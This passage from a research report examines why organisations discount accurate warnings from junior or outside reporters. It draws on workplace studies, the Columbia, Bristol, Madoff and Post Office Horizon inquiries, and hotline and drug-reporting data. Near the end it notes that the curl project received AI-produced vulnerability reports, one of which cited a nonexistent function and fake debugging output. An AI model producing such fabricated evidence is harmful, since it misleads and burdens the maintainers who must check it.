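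Brooks reports that speaking up more often brought more recognition to employees who were white or had been with their employer for more than a year, but not to others. This is discouraging for newcomers who hope to overcome doubt by persisting. It is also bad practice to give people no more recognition for speaking up again when they have new evidence, such as a second test.

The ratings may partly reflect what supervisors remember. In *Voice Echoes*, Nieberle and Fladerer (2025) reviewed 163 articles about what happens after employees speak up, which researchers call "employee voice". They point out that supervisors have to recall someone's contributions to rate them, and that people more readily recall behaviour that fits their opinion of the person. A supervisor may have believed a new hire's warning in March and forgotten by December who gave it. Harrison, one of the credit-union researchers,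 thinks that supervisors hear these employees but dismiss what they say. The ratings fit both explanations. The difference matters for safety because a company can still fix a flaw after forgetting who reported it, but won't if it never believed the report.

Research on employee voice has mostly measured how often people speak, not how good their contributions are. Newer studies measure quality, usually by whether a contribution is well reasoned, feasible, original and good for the organisation. Nieberle and Fladerer report that managers are more likely to endorse higher-quality contributions, so content matters as well as status. But these measures rely on recipients' opinions of the contribution. A manager who looks down on a speaker may also find the speaker's reasoning weaker, and the study will then record the manager's bias as a low-quality contribution.

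Speakers' own judgement of their contributions is no more reliable as a measure of quality. In some of the studies that Nieberle and Fladerer reviewed, employees thought less of their contributions after being rejected by a manager or shunned by colleagues. A tester who gets a cold reply to an accurate report may likewise decide that the report was bad.

Another weakness is that researchers use "endorsement" for many different responses by managers, such as agreeing with a warning, passing it on, promising resources or changing a procedure. A study that counts all of these as endorsement cannot distinguish managers who disbelieved a warning from managers who believed it and did nothing. An AI company therefore can't learn from much of the literature which failure is more common.

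### When low standing did not hurt

Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024), in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, analysed over two million reports that employees of listed American companies had made through internal reporting systems. Managers were more likely to find a report credible, and to act on it, when it was secondhand than when the reporter described their own experience.

Managers may have had good reason to trust a complaint more when a colleague passed it on, because colleagues can screen out complaints they doubt. Suppose colleagues pass on 80 per cent of the true complaints they hear and 40 per cent of the false ones. Being passed on then doubles a complaint's likelihood ratio. If the ratio was originally 3, like that of the new source's report in the password example, it rises to 6. With a prior of 1 per cent, the probability of a flaw is then nearly 6 per cent instead of about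 3. A relayed complaint is stronger evidence overall only if this gain is greater than the loss from details dropped in the retelling.

The records cannot show whether the managers were right, because the outcome they measure is the managers' own judgement of credibility. The data would look the same if managers were unfair to people who reported their own experience. How often hotline reports prove correct needs separate evidence. But the finding counts against the simple theory that recipients always discount whoever is furthest from the facts.

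Outsiders can also have an advantage. *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* (Menon and Pfeffer, 2003) describes how managers at two companies preferred outside knowledge to that of their own staff. The paper suggests that managers lose less standing by learning from a competitor than from a colleague, and that outside knowledge seems special because they see fewer of its faults. These were case studies, and they don't establish whether the outside knowledge was better or worse.

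This appears to contradict the experiments in which people resisted criticism more when it came from outsiders. The difference may be that the managers in the case studies were looking for something useful, whereas the participants in the experiments were hearing a complaint about their own group. Similarly, a company invites a consultant who has a method to sell, but not an outside researcher who has a flaw to report.

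Speaking up can raise a person's status. *Constructive Opinions Welcomed*, an article from New York University's Stern School of Business, describes three studies by Mona Weiss and Elizabeth Morrison: a two-wave online survey, an experiment with written scenarios and a laboratory experiment with teams. In all three, people who spoke up gained status, partly because others saw them as more confident and competent. In the survey and the scenario experiment, but not in the laboratory, they also gained status because they seemed to care about their colleagues.

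This is good news for junior staff who worry about their reputation. However, Weiss and Morrison studied how speaking up affected the speaker's status, not whether the speaker was right or anyone used the advice. A team may admire a new member for raising a problem and still go ahead with the launch.

### Status as a sign of competence

Several explanations could account for discounting, and they call for different remedies. The most obvious is that recipients use status to judge competence when they have little other information. The auditors seem to have done this without realising it. Later in the experiment, Gold and colleagues told each auditor either that the specialist held a relevant professional certificate or that the specialist played tennis with senior partners at the firm. Ratings of competence rose sharply after the auditors learned about the certificate but not after they learned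 about the tennis, so they could distinguish status from competence when a single fact drew their attention.

The auditors followed an objection to the client's rate more closely when they thought the specialist was influential, but their ratings of the specialist's competence made no detectable difference. The news about tennis also made them more willing to go against the client than the news about the certificate did. These results suggest that a company could not fully solve the problem by giving its triage team better information about reporters' skill.

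Gold and colleagues conclude that auditors wanted an ally. An auditor who challenges a client may face an argument and a missed deadline, and a well-connected specialist offers some protection. This evidence is weaker than the rest because they measured how influential the auditors thought the specialist was, instead of varying that influence, so something else about the auditors could explain the link.

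An engineer at an AI company may face a similar choice if escalating a report could delay a launch. She might believe a newcomer's report and still escalate the safety team's first, because her managers will take that one seriously. Showing her that the newcomer's reports are nearly always confirmed would not help much, since she already believes the report but lacks support for acting on it.

The credit-union results raise a different problem for this explanation. Gold and colleagues list gender among the characteristics that people broadly associate with social status. The credit-union researchers expected supervisors to listen more to men, but supervisors gave more credit to women. Harrison attributes this to men being a small minority among both supervisors and staff. If he is right, a person's standing depends on who is typical of that workplace. A historian who tests chatbots for a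 company full of machine-learning engineers could have low standing there despite high standing elsewhere.

### Suspicion of motive

Recipients may also doubt the reporter's motives. Stubben and colleagues ran experiments to explain why managers preferred secondhand reports, and the results suggest that managers suspected self-interest when people reported their own experience. They seem to have assumed that only a legitimate concern would get passed along. *The Power of Reputations* (2008) describes a similar preference in decisions about admitting new members to a group. Information about a candidate's sacrifices to join the group had more influence when it came from a third party than from the candidate.

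Perceived loyalty also matters within groups. In the experiments in *Responses to within‐group criticism* (2007), participants were most sensitive to comments from members who had previously broken the group's norms, partly because of how strongly they thought those members identified with the group. Participants bristled at these members' praise as well as their criticism, so dislike of bad news alone would not explain the reaction.

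Suspicion is sometimes reasonable, because people who stand to gain from a claim are more likely to make it when it is false. This raises the false-alarm rate and makes every such report weaker evidence. In the invented case of the deleted folder, the bookkeeper might want a refund. But she is also the person most likely to know what was in the folder, and people harmed by a product nearly always have some stake in the outcome. A company that doubts them for that reason will discount many of its best witnesses. It should find out how often such claims prove false before deciding how much to doubt them.

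Suspicion about motives can't explain all of the discounting. The specialist worked for the auditors' own firm in every version of the case, and nothing suggested that the ordinary specialist had worse motives than the one on the charity board.

### Threat to the manager

A warning can imply that the recipient has made a mistake. Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel argued in 2014 that managers who doubt their own competence avoid staff input because it threatens their self-image. This would explain why a manager might dismiss an accurate warning more firmly than a trivial one.

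Nieberle and Fladerer find a flaw in the usual experiments on this idea, including that of Fast and colleagues. In the typical scenario, a manager proposes a plan and a team member criticises it and suggests another, which both comments on the task and contradicts the manager. Nieberle and Fladerer contrast the request to "first review the evidence from our customers" with the same request prefaced by "I disagree with your proposal". If managers react badly only to the second, they feel threatened by the contradiction rather than the information.

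That matters for incident reports because many of them contradict nobody in particular. A user who reports that a chatbot gave a dangerous dose has probably never heard of the engineer who approved the release. The engineer may still feel accused, but probably less than if a colleague had called the release a mistake in a meeting. Threat therefore explains how managers treat their own staff better than it explains how they treat strangers. This explanation also fits Menon and Pfeffer's cases, where managers found it easier to learn from outsiders than from colleagues.

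The auditing experiment is a weak test because the specialist criticised a rate chosen by the client, not the auditor. Auditors might have been less receptive to a high-status critic if they had chosen the rate themselves.

### Warnings and suggestions

People generally receive suggestions better than warnings. Nieberle and Fladerer found that people responded mostly favourably to suggestions for improvement but had mixed responses to concerns. They think the good intentions behind a concern may be harder to recognise. Elizabeth McClean and colleagues reported in *The Social Consequences of Voice* (2018) that people who offered ideas gained more status than those who pointed out problems. Weiss and Morrison's findings therefore apply less clearly to safety warnings, because NYU Stern describes the speakers in their studies as raising suggestions and opinions as well as concerns.

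Despite the number of studies, the evidence about warnings is also limited. Nieberle and Fladerer found that most researchers used questionnaires about suggestions, even when their theories covered all kinds of constructive comments. Incident reports usually contain only a warning, and an outside researcher without access to the system's internals often can't propose a fix.

Staff who bring a solution along with a problem, as managers often tell them to, may get a worse response. Nieberle and Fladerer cite 2022 work by Burris and colleagues, which concluded that managers respond less favourably to messages that mix concerns and suggestions because such messages take more effort to process. A reporter may do better to describe the flaw clearly and suggest a fix in a second message.

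Low status may count against reporters more when they give a warning than when they give good news, but the evidence for this is slight. In the auditing experiment, the specialist's status made a difference of 0.22 percentage points when the specialist objected to the client's rate and 0.06 points when the specialist agreed with good reasons. The gap between these effects was statistically significant, on a one-sided test, for the lowest rate the auditors would accept, but not for their best estimate of the rate. This roughly fits the idea that status matters most when acting on a message will cause trouble.

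### Speaking with authority

How a reporter should phrase a warning depends on the reporter's status. In *Expertise in your midst*, Loyd, Whitson and Thomas-Hunt (2010) had high-status and low-status experts share their knowledge in either a powerful style, which is direct, or a less powerful one, which has more hesitation and hedging. High-status experts had more influence when they used the powerful style, and low-status experts had more when they used the less powerful one. Listeners also liked experts better when their style matched their status, which partly explained the influence.

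The low-status experts in this experiment had real expertise, and stating it firmly did not make it less reliable. The result therefore comes closer to showing unwarranted discounting than a survey of supervisors can. But Loyd and colleagues studied influence and liking, not whether listeners reached the right answer.

This result complicates triage, because asking reporters how sure they are helps a company only if they answer honestly. A junior tester who is certain that an agent leaks passwords may write that it "might possibly" do so, because she has learned that certainty annoys people. Her message then looks the same as one from a tester who is unsure. The company may recover some of the lost information by adding a separate field for a probability to the report form, although a confident estimate from an unknown person could annoy the reader just as much.

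Loyd and colleagues advise low-status experts to tell listeners about their expertise before using a powerful style. A pharmacist could begin her message about a chatbot's advice by saying that she is a pharmacist. An anonymous reporter would have to give up some anonymity to do the same.

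## What happened when organisations set accurate warnings aside?

Experiments can show that people give a message too little weight because of who sent it, but these mistakes don't lead to deaths or prison sentences. Public inquiries examine cases where dismissing a warning did have such consequences. They can use internal records, and by the time they report, events have usually shown who was right. Official investigations into a space shuttle, a children's heart unit, an investment fraud and an accounting system each traced accurate warnings to the people who set them aside.

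### Columbia

When the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a NASA group that reviews launch film spotted the strike the next morning. No camera had a clear view of the impact, and the group had never seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. Its chair, Bob Page, asked a manager to look into getting pictures of the wing in orbit, which meant approaching the military. This was the first of three such requests from NASA engineers or managers, but the shuttle programme's management never had the pictures taken.

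The people who wanted them were not junior. Rodney Rocha was NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, and the team studying the strike included specialists from NASA and its contractors. But the team had no clear place in the hierarchy. Under NASA's procedures, it should have become a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and a reporting line to the programme's managers. That never happened, and the team's only guidance was a deadline. On 19 January, Rocha e-mailed a manager in the engineering directorate to ask whether the astronauts would inspect the wing, but he never received an answer.

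The team's evidence was worrying but incomplete. A program called Crater predicted that the debris would have gone deeper than the full thickness of the heat-protection tiles. The engineers discounted this result, partly because Crater had predicted more damage than occurred in tests. However, those tests used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the engineers estimated the foam at about 1,200 cubic inches, so Crater's record of overpredicting damage was of little relevance. The engineers whose own warning failed had therefore discounted a warning from software, partly because of that record.

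The engineers also used a similar program for the wing's leading edge, which was made of a different material. It predicted a hole if debris struck at more than 15 degrees, and in one of the team's scenarios the foam hit at 21 degrees. The program's data came from tests with ice. The engineers judged that foam, being less dense, would not get through the edge, although some were uncomfortable with this reasoning.

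Managers had already decided that the strike posed no safety problem. They said so on the afternoon of 17 January, before any analysis had started, citing the toughness of the leading edge and the speed of the impact. Four days later Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, told a meeting that there was little anyone could do about damage, so it was "not really a factor during the flight". She was more interested in the reasons NASA had given for continuing to fly after an earlier foam loss, because the next launch might depend on them. She looked them up that morning and called them "lousy" in an e-mail to her boss.

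On 1 February, Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. Hot gas had entered through a hole in the wing's leading edge. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board worked out a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home, which casts doubt on Ham's belief that nothing could be done.

### Children's heart surgery in Bristol

Stephen Bolsin joined the Bristol Royal Infirmary as a consultant anaesthetist in September 1988. He was a senior doctor, but he was new and he was not a surgeon. *Learning from Bristol* (2001), the report of the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry chaired by Ian Kennedy, covers children's heart surgery at the hospital from 1984 to 1995. Bolsin told the inquiry that he soon became worried about how long operations took and how long children spent on bypass, when a machine does the work of the heart and lungs. He was comparing Bristol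 with the Brompton Hospital in London, where he had seen the work done faster. Being new helped him because he had not yet come to regard Bristol's times as normal.

In 1990 Bolsin wrote to John Roylance, the doctor who ran the hospital, about the death rate. He also began collecting figures on the unit's results, though he could not tell the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry when he started, and he agreed that his memory for dates was not always reliable. Later he took his concerns to John Farndon, the professor of surgery. Farndon told the Inquiry that he then heard similar worries from other consultants, and that he discussed Bolsin's concerns with colleagues in "corridor conversations".

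Roylance held that clinical results were a matter for clinicians. The surgeons tended to attribute poor results to small numbers and unusually sick children, and expected to improve. Small numbers were a plausible explanation for any single year's results, but became less plausible as the years were added together. According to a timeline by the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry, the unit reported 25 procedures on children under one for 1987, with 7 deaths. If a typical unit lost one in five such patients (an illustrative figure), it would have a 22 per cent chance of at least 7 deaths in 25 operations through bad luck alone. If the same results continued for five years, the chance of at least 35 deaths in 125 operations would be about 2 per cent.

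The inquiry estimated that between 1991 and 1995, after Bolsin's letter, 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery at Bristol than would have died at a typical unit.

### Bernard Madoff

Harry Markopolos was an options specialist at a Boston investment firm when colleagues asked him to reproduce the remarkably steady returns of Bernard Madoff, a New York money manager. He concluded that the returns were impossible, and from 2000 he sent several submissions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. His 2005 submission listed about 30 warning signs. For example, Madoff claimed to protect his shares by trading in index options, but anyone could check from published trading figures that too few of these options existed to cover the sums he managed.

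Markopolos worked for a rival firm and had never worked for Madoff or invested with him. Madoff was a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) examined how SEC staff handled the complaints. An examiner who had already inspected Madoff's firm told colleagues that Markopolos did not understand its operations in as much detail as the examiners did. But much of what the examiners knew came from Madoff, and Markopolos's argument about options did not depend on it.

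The SEC responded to the 2005 submission by opening an investigation. Its staff caught Madoff in contradictions, then closed the case without establishing from an independent source whether his trades had taken place. The ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says* notes that, according to investigators, his firm may have carried out none of its claimed trades for about 13 years. A request to the clearing house that held the shares would have exposed this with almost no effort. By the time Madoff confessed in December 2008, his customers had lost between $17 billion and $20 billion of the money they had paid in.

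ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Inspector General Report* (2009) quotes the Inspector General's conclusion that the SEC had received "more than ample information" to justify a thorough investigation of Madoff. SEC staff listened to the stranger who warned them and checked some of what he said, but they did not make the most important check.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who run branches under contract, complained that it was showing losses that had not happened. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that these complaints began almost as soon as the system was in use and grew louder over the years.

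Most sub-postmasters had little evidence except their word. They knew what transactions they had handled, but they could not inspect the software. Their contracts also gave the Post Office grounds to demand the missing money from them, so they had an obvious motive to blame the computer. They reported problems to a helpline, and later to Members of Parliament and the courts. The Post Office replied that Horizon's data was reliable, and until 2013 it used that data to prosecute people for theft, fraud and false accounting.

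Some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false losses. Wyn Williams, who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, is satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known the same. Those who knew were concealing a fault or leaving it alone, not discounting the complaints. It is less clear how many of the others sincerely trusted the system, because Williams has left the evidence about who knew what to later volumes, which are not yet out. The Post Office (2025) admitted less than the inquiry had already found when it apologised for not listening to postmasters.

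Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held thousands more responsible for losses. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that Williams saw a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves because of what happened to them. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion in compensation by 30 September 2026.

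### Who had to prove what

NASA originally required that the shuttle's fuel tank shed no debris that could endanger the crew, so a foam strike counted as a fault unless someone showed it was harmless. But shuttles kept landing safely after strikes, and by 2003 managers assumed foam was harmless. To show otherwise, the engineers needed pictures, which they could not get without the managers' support.

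The sub-postmasters faced a similar problem. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The best evidence was in technical records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office, both of which were on the other side of the dispute.

In both cases, the recipients wanted proof of a fault before they would look for one. An organisation can reasonably ask a reporter for some evidence, since it can't be expected to disprove every complaint. But under the rule for checking improbable reports, the reporter needs only enough evidence to make a check worthwhile. For example, a sub-postmaster who could show that a loss appeared when the system restarted had done enough to justify having an engineer spend an afternoon on it.

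### Expertise and job titles

Recipients also judged reporters' expertise by their positions, although the warnings often depended on knowledge that those positions did not reveal. Bolsin was an anaesthetist rather than a surgeon, but an anaesthetist watches the whole operation and knows how long the child has been on bypass. Sub-postmasters did not need to be software engineers to tell whether £2,000 had gone missing from a till. Markopolos knew more about options than the staff who assessed him, many of whom had little experience of such investigations.

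A title or certification can also lead people to trust an analysis too much. Boeing had certified the engineer who ran the Crater program after the foam strike. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this engineer had used the program only twice before and had reservations about using it on such a large piece of foam, but did not consult Boeing's more experienced staff in California.

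### The chain of command

As a warning passes up a hierarchy, people tend to leave out the doubts attached to it. The engineers studying Columbia's wing made several shaky assumptions, and nobody fully explained these to the managers who relied on the result. On 20 January, a manager wrote a log entry comparing the foam to a piece lost on a flight three months earlier. The two pieces were roughly the same size, but the earlier one had hit a booster rocket and the new one had hit the wing. A manager who read the entry would have found it reassuring, even though it left out this crucial difference.

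In Bristol, James Wisheart, the senior of the two surgeons whose work was in question, also held management posts in the hospital. A doctor who complained about the surgeons through the usual route therefore had to complain to one of them. Bolsin said Wisheart rebuked him for writing to Roylance.

Filtering out warnings can also discourage people from raising them again. A few days after his unanswered e-mail, Rocha drafted a much blunter one about the decision not to get pictures, but didn't send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. Airlines train their crews to overcome this kind of reluctance. Someone who read only the messages that managers received would have thought Rocha had stopped worrying.

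### One complaint at a time

Many sub-postmasters have testified that the helpline told them nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. Whether or not the helpline staff believed this, a complaint is less useful as evidence when its recipient considers it alone. Suppose that dishonest or muddled people would blame the computer an average of ten times a year even if it worked perfectly, and that a faulty system would raise the average to twenty. Someone who handles a single complaint can't tell whether a fault caused it. But if someone counts the complaints and finds twenty in a year, that total is about 48 times as likely with the faulty system as with the sound one, provided that the complaints arise independently.

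The sub-postmasters formed an alliance in 2009, and about 555 of them later took the Post Office to court. The judge accepted their main contentions.

The SEC had the same difficulty internally. At one point its Washington and New York offices were both examining Madoff, and neither knew about the other's work until Madoff mentioned it. In Bristol, several consultants discussed their worries only in corridors, so nobody could put them together.

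NASA undercounted its foam losses. To support the claim that foam was unlikely to come off the same part of the tank again, its safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that it would not. The calculation left out three known losses and treated flights without usable pictures as flights without a loss. When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had the old pictures searched again, NASA found two more losses, which brought the rate to about one flight in ten.

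### The trouble with choosing cases by their outcome

All four cases are famous because the warning was right and the result was terrible, so they can't show how often warnings from low-status reporters prove correct. A few such cases would occur even if organisations weighed every warning perfectly. Juniors and outsiders would also appear in many of them without any bias, because there are more juniors and outsiders. If nine out of ten people who could notice a fault are junior, then nine out of ten ignored warnings will come from juniors even when recipients ignore everyone equally.

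The Columbia Accident Investigation Board nearly made a similar error. It noticed that five of the seven known losses of foam from one part of the tank had happened on Columbia, which looked bad for NASA. But cameras had photographed that part on 26 of Columbia's 28 flights and only 14 of Discovery's 30. The Board concluded that this difference in coverage probably explained the pattern. By its own figures, though, Columbia made about 36 per cent of the photographed flights and had 71 per cent of the known losses, so the difference in coverage may be only part of the explanation.

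NASA's records also contain warnings that never became famous. After debris gouged the wing of the shuttle Atlantis in March 1992, NASA closed the matter as unexplained but probably caused by orbital debris. Its safety office was still raising concerns two days before the next launch. Managers cleared the flight anyway, and the shuttle returned safely. If it had been lost, the safety office's concerns would now be a standard example of an ignored warning.

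Hindsight also makes a warning look clearer than it did when it arrived. Furniss reported in *Flight International* that the Board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told Congress before the Board published its report that nobody knew whether pictures of the wing would have changed the outcome. Someone who knows that Madoff was a fraud reads the 30 warning signs differently from an official who has seen many other complaints about successful fund managers.

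Still, some of the evidence predates the loss of Columbia, so hindsight can't have shaped it. Ham called the reasons for flying "lousy" while the shuttle was in orbit. In 1990, a study by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback had put the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per mission. They attributed roughly 40 per cent of that risk, or about 1 in 2,500 per mission, to debris. That was an average over all flights, and the risk must have been higher on a flight where engineers had seen a large piece of debris hit the wing.

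The SEC should have checked Madoff's trades with an independent source even if he had turned out to be honest. It did badly given what it knew, how easy the check was and how large the alleged fraud was. NASA probably did badly too. Bristol's response is harder to judge in the first year or two, when the numbers were small, and easier to judge by the mid-1990s.

The cases also show that the mechanisms are real. One well-documented example is enough to establish that two offices of the same regulator can investigate the same man without either knowing about the other's investigation, but the cases are no help in estimating how common this is.

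### Was it the reporter's standing?

Even if recipients were wrong to set the warnings aside, their reasons may have had nothing to do with who gave the warnings. The record would look much the same under two other explanations.

A shared false belief can lower the probability that recipients assign to a danger before they hear a warning. Suppose NASA's managers thought there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that foam had fatally damaged the wing. A warning from a trusted source with a likelihood ratio of 16 would have raised this only to about 0.16 per cent. Managers might have dismissed that too, so the engineers' lack of standing may have made no difference. The problem was the managers' belief, which rested mainly on the survival of earlier shuttles. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance",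 in which people gradually come to see an anomaly as normal.

Schedule pressure gives managers a reason to avoid bad news from anyone, including people they trust, because acting on it could make them miss a deadline. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. By December 2002 the programme had used up all the slack in its schedule.

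An earlier flight helps to separate these explanations. In December 1988, the same film-review group found that debris had hit the shuttle Atlantis, and Mission Control promptly asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. In 2003 the group raised a similar alarm about Columbia, and managers declined to have the wing inspected. Because the same group raised both alarms, its standing is unlikely to explain the different responses. The comparison is imperfect because Columbia carried no robotic arm on that flight, so an inspection by the crew would have required a spacewalk. But taking the requested pictures from the ground would have required neither an arm nor a spacewalk.

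The group's experience in October 2002 supports the same conclusion. It recommended that NASA formally classify a large foam loss as an anomaly, which would have required someone to resolve the problem or show that it was safe before the next launch. NASA had given that classification to every earlier loss of this kind that it knew about. This time, managers refused and let flights continue. Standing may still have mattered in smaller ways, since Vaughan counts "allegiance to hierarchy" among the features of NASA's culture. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed the loss of Columbia to "system effects", meaning the way decisions at one level of the organisation affect others, and not mainly to who had raised concerns.

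Bristol also had a warning from someone with more authority than Bolsin. In 1987, a year before Bolsin arrived, Catherine Hawkins, who ran the regional health authority, took concerns about the heart unit to Roylance. By her account, Roylance blamed an individual who soon retired, but he told the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry that he would not have given that explanation. Some of the concerns that reached the region at the time were probably about adult surgery, so her warning was not quite the same as Bolsin's. Still, the episode suggests that higher rank alone would not have been enough to get Bolsin's concerns acted on.

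The Madoff case offers the strongest evidence that a reporter's standing mattered, because an official cited Markopolos's position as an outsider as a reason to doubt him. Yet the SEC also missed the fraud when the doubts came from a more established source. During a routine inspection of a respected investment firm, SEC examiners found internal e-mails that questioned Madoff's returns, but the examination of Madoff that followed did not uncover the fraud. The SEC Office of Inspector General found no evidence that financial or other improper connections to Madoff had influenced the staff. Inexperience and poor checking can explain much of the failure without any prejudice against Markopolos, though his standing probably made it easier for staff to stop looking.

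The sub-postmasters had the lowest standing of the reporters in the four cases, and the Post Office's refusal to believe them fits the theory of unwarranted discounting well. However, the company kept resisting after Members of Parliament took up their cause. Admitting the fault would have undermined its prosecutions and its claims for missing money, so it had a motive to reject the complaint whoever made it.

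*Thirlwall Inquiry Report Published* (2026) summarises a more recent inquiry, into events at the Countess of Chester Hospital. It was published by Bond Turner, a law firm that represented families at the inquiry. Senior doctors at the hospital had raised concerns about Lucy Letby, a nurse whom juries later convicted of murdering babies. The inquiry found that managers did not act on these concerns with the necessary urgency. Several medical experts dispute the convictions, so it is not settled that the doctors were right. But the managers hesitated even though the doctors had rank, medical expertise and years of experience in the unit.

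## How often are reports from new or unvetted sources right, and what do the wrong ones cost?

Public inquiries can't show what share of warnings prove wrong, and few organisations publish that figure. In the available records, between one in 30 and one in three reports from anonymous or unknown reporters were confirmed. Corporate investigators confirm about a third of the anonymous allegations on which they reach a conclusion. At the curl software project, where strangers send most of the security reports, the rate fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, but had recovered by April 2026.

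### Corporate hotlines

The largest set of figures on internal reports is in NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, which covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, investigators found 44 per cent of allegations at least partly correct. The rate was 50 per cent when reporters gave their names and 34 per cent when they didn't. NAVEX sells reporting systems to employers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such reports are worth receiving. Its data also covers only organisations that use its systems.

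The calculation also leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. This probably raises the confirmation rate for anonymous reports more than for named ones, because investigators often can't ask anonymous reporters anything further. At the median organisation, the reporter returned to the reporting system in only 31 per cent of anonymous cases. Suppose investigators drop 30 of every 100 anonymous reports for lack of information, but only 10 of every 100 named ones. They would then confirm about 24 of every 100 anonymous reports and 45 of every 100 named ones, a wider gap than the one between the published rates.

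On the other hand, part of the gap may have nothing to do with anonymity. People tend to give their names for the kinds of report that investigators can confirm most easily. Only 8 per cent of data privacy reports were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 74 per cent of the allegations. For discrimination, 40 per cent of reports were anonymous and the confirmation rate was 32 per cent. A lost laptop leaves more evidence than a biased remark, regardless of who reports it. The intake method matters too. Website reports were more often anonymous than telephone reports, yet investigators confirmed more of them (39 per cent against 33).

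All these rates depend on the employer's own verdict. Investigators confirmed only 16 per cent of allegations of retaliation, in which someone says the organisation or a manager punished them for speaking up. This figure is a poor guide to how often the reporters were right, because retaliation is hard to prove and the employer is investigating its own conduct, though many of the allegations may be mistaken.

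An employer can reasonably give an anonymous allegation somewhat less weight than a named one. But these figures don't support ignoring anonymous reports, because a serious report is worth checking even when the chance that it's right is far below a quarter.

Fraud investigators know more about how much tips help than about how often tips are wrong. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) studied 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. Tips led to the discovery of 43 per cent of these frauds, according to Accounting Today. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of the tips came from employees, 21 per cent from customers and 11 per cent from vendors. Tips from customers and vendors therefore exposed about one in seven of the frauds. The study includes only discovered frauds, so it leaves out tips about frauds that didn't exist.

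Stubben and Welch (2020) found, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, that listed American firms that received more internal reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and government fines later, and to pay less in settlements. They analysed nearly two million reports from over 1,000 firms. The data came from NAVEX, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch interpret a high volume of reports as a sign that management is trying to deal with problems early.

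The reports may have prevented some lawsuits, but good management may also lead to both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Either way, the finding is evidence against treating a low number of reports as a sign that a reporting system works well.

### Patients and side effects

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and pharmacists, and many also accept them from patients. Regulators usually cannot prove a single report right or wrong, because a patient who had a headache after taking a drug might have had one anyway. They therefore look for combinations of drug and reaction that are reported more often than expected.

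*Evaluation of Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions to the UK 'Yellow Card Scheme'* (Avery et al., 2011) compared about 5,200 reports from patients with about 20,900 from professionals. Patients listed more suspected reactions per report than professionals (a median of three against two), described them in more detail and said more about the effect on their lives. Adding the patients' reports to the professionals' identified 47 serious reactions that the drugs' official product information did not mention. These were unconfirmed leads for the regulator, so they do not show how often patients were right.

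In a Dutch study, *The Quality of Clinical Information in Adverse Drug Reaction Reports by Patients and Healthcare Professionals*, Rolfes and colleagues (2017) compared reports of 197 cases that both a patient and the patient's own health professional had reported. The two groups did not differ significantly overall in how much of the relevant clinical information they supplied. Patients whose doctors also file a report may be better informed than most, so the result may not hold for all patients. It is still evidence against assuming that a lay reporter leaves out what an expert needs.

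### The curl project

Daniel Stenberg, who founded the program curl and leads its development, has published enough about its security reports to show how the share that are confirmed can change over time. Curl has an estimated 30 billion installations, but only a small team handles reports of vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker could exploit. The project used to pay for confirmed reports, from $500 for a minor vulnerability to $10,000 for a critical one.

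*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which Stenberg estimated that one in six reports used to be correct, but only one in 20 or 30 was by the time of the talk. He blamed people who asked an AI model to find a vulnerability and sent in whatever it produced. One report from May 2025 described an attack on curl in convincing detail and included output from a debugging tool, but the function it named did not exist and the output was fake.

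The high volume of reports continued into the new year. In *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, an email to curl's followers, Stenberg (2026) wrote that seven reports had arrived within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none identified a vulnerability. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January.

By April the situation had reversed. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that 15 to 16 per cent of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, although reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025 and nearly all involved AI. He dated the change to March.

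| Period | Volume of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flood of AI reports | Less than half the 2025 rate | About 17% |
| 2025 to early 2026 | More than double earlier years | About 3 to 5% |
| April 2026 | About double 2025 | 15 to 16% |

Stenberg writes in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. In April he had expected to publish about 50 in the whole year.

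### Why the rate recovered

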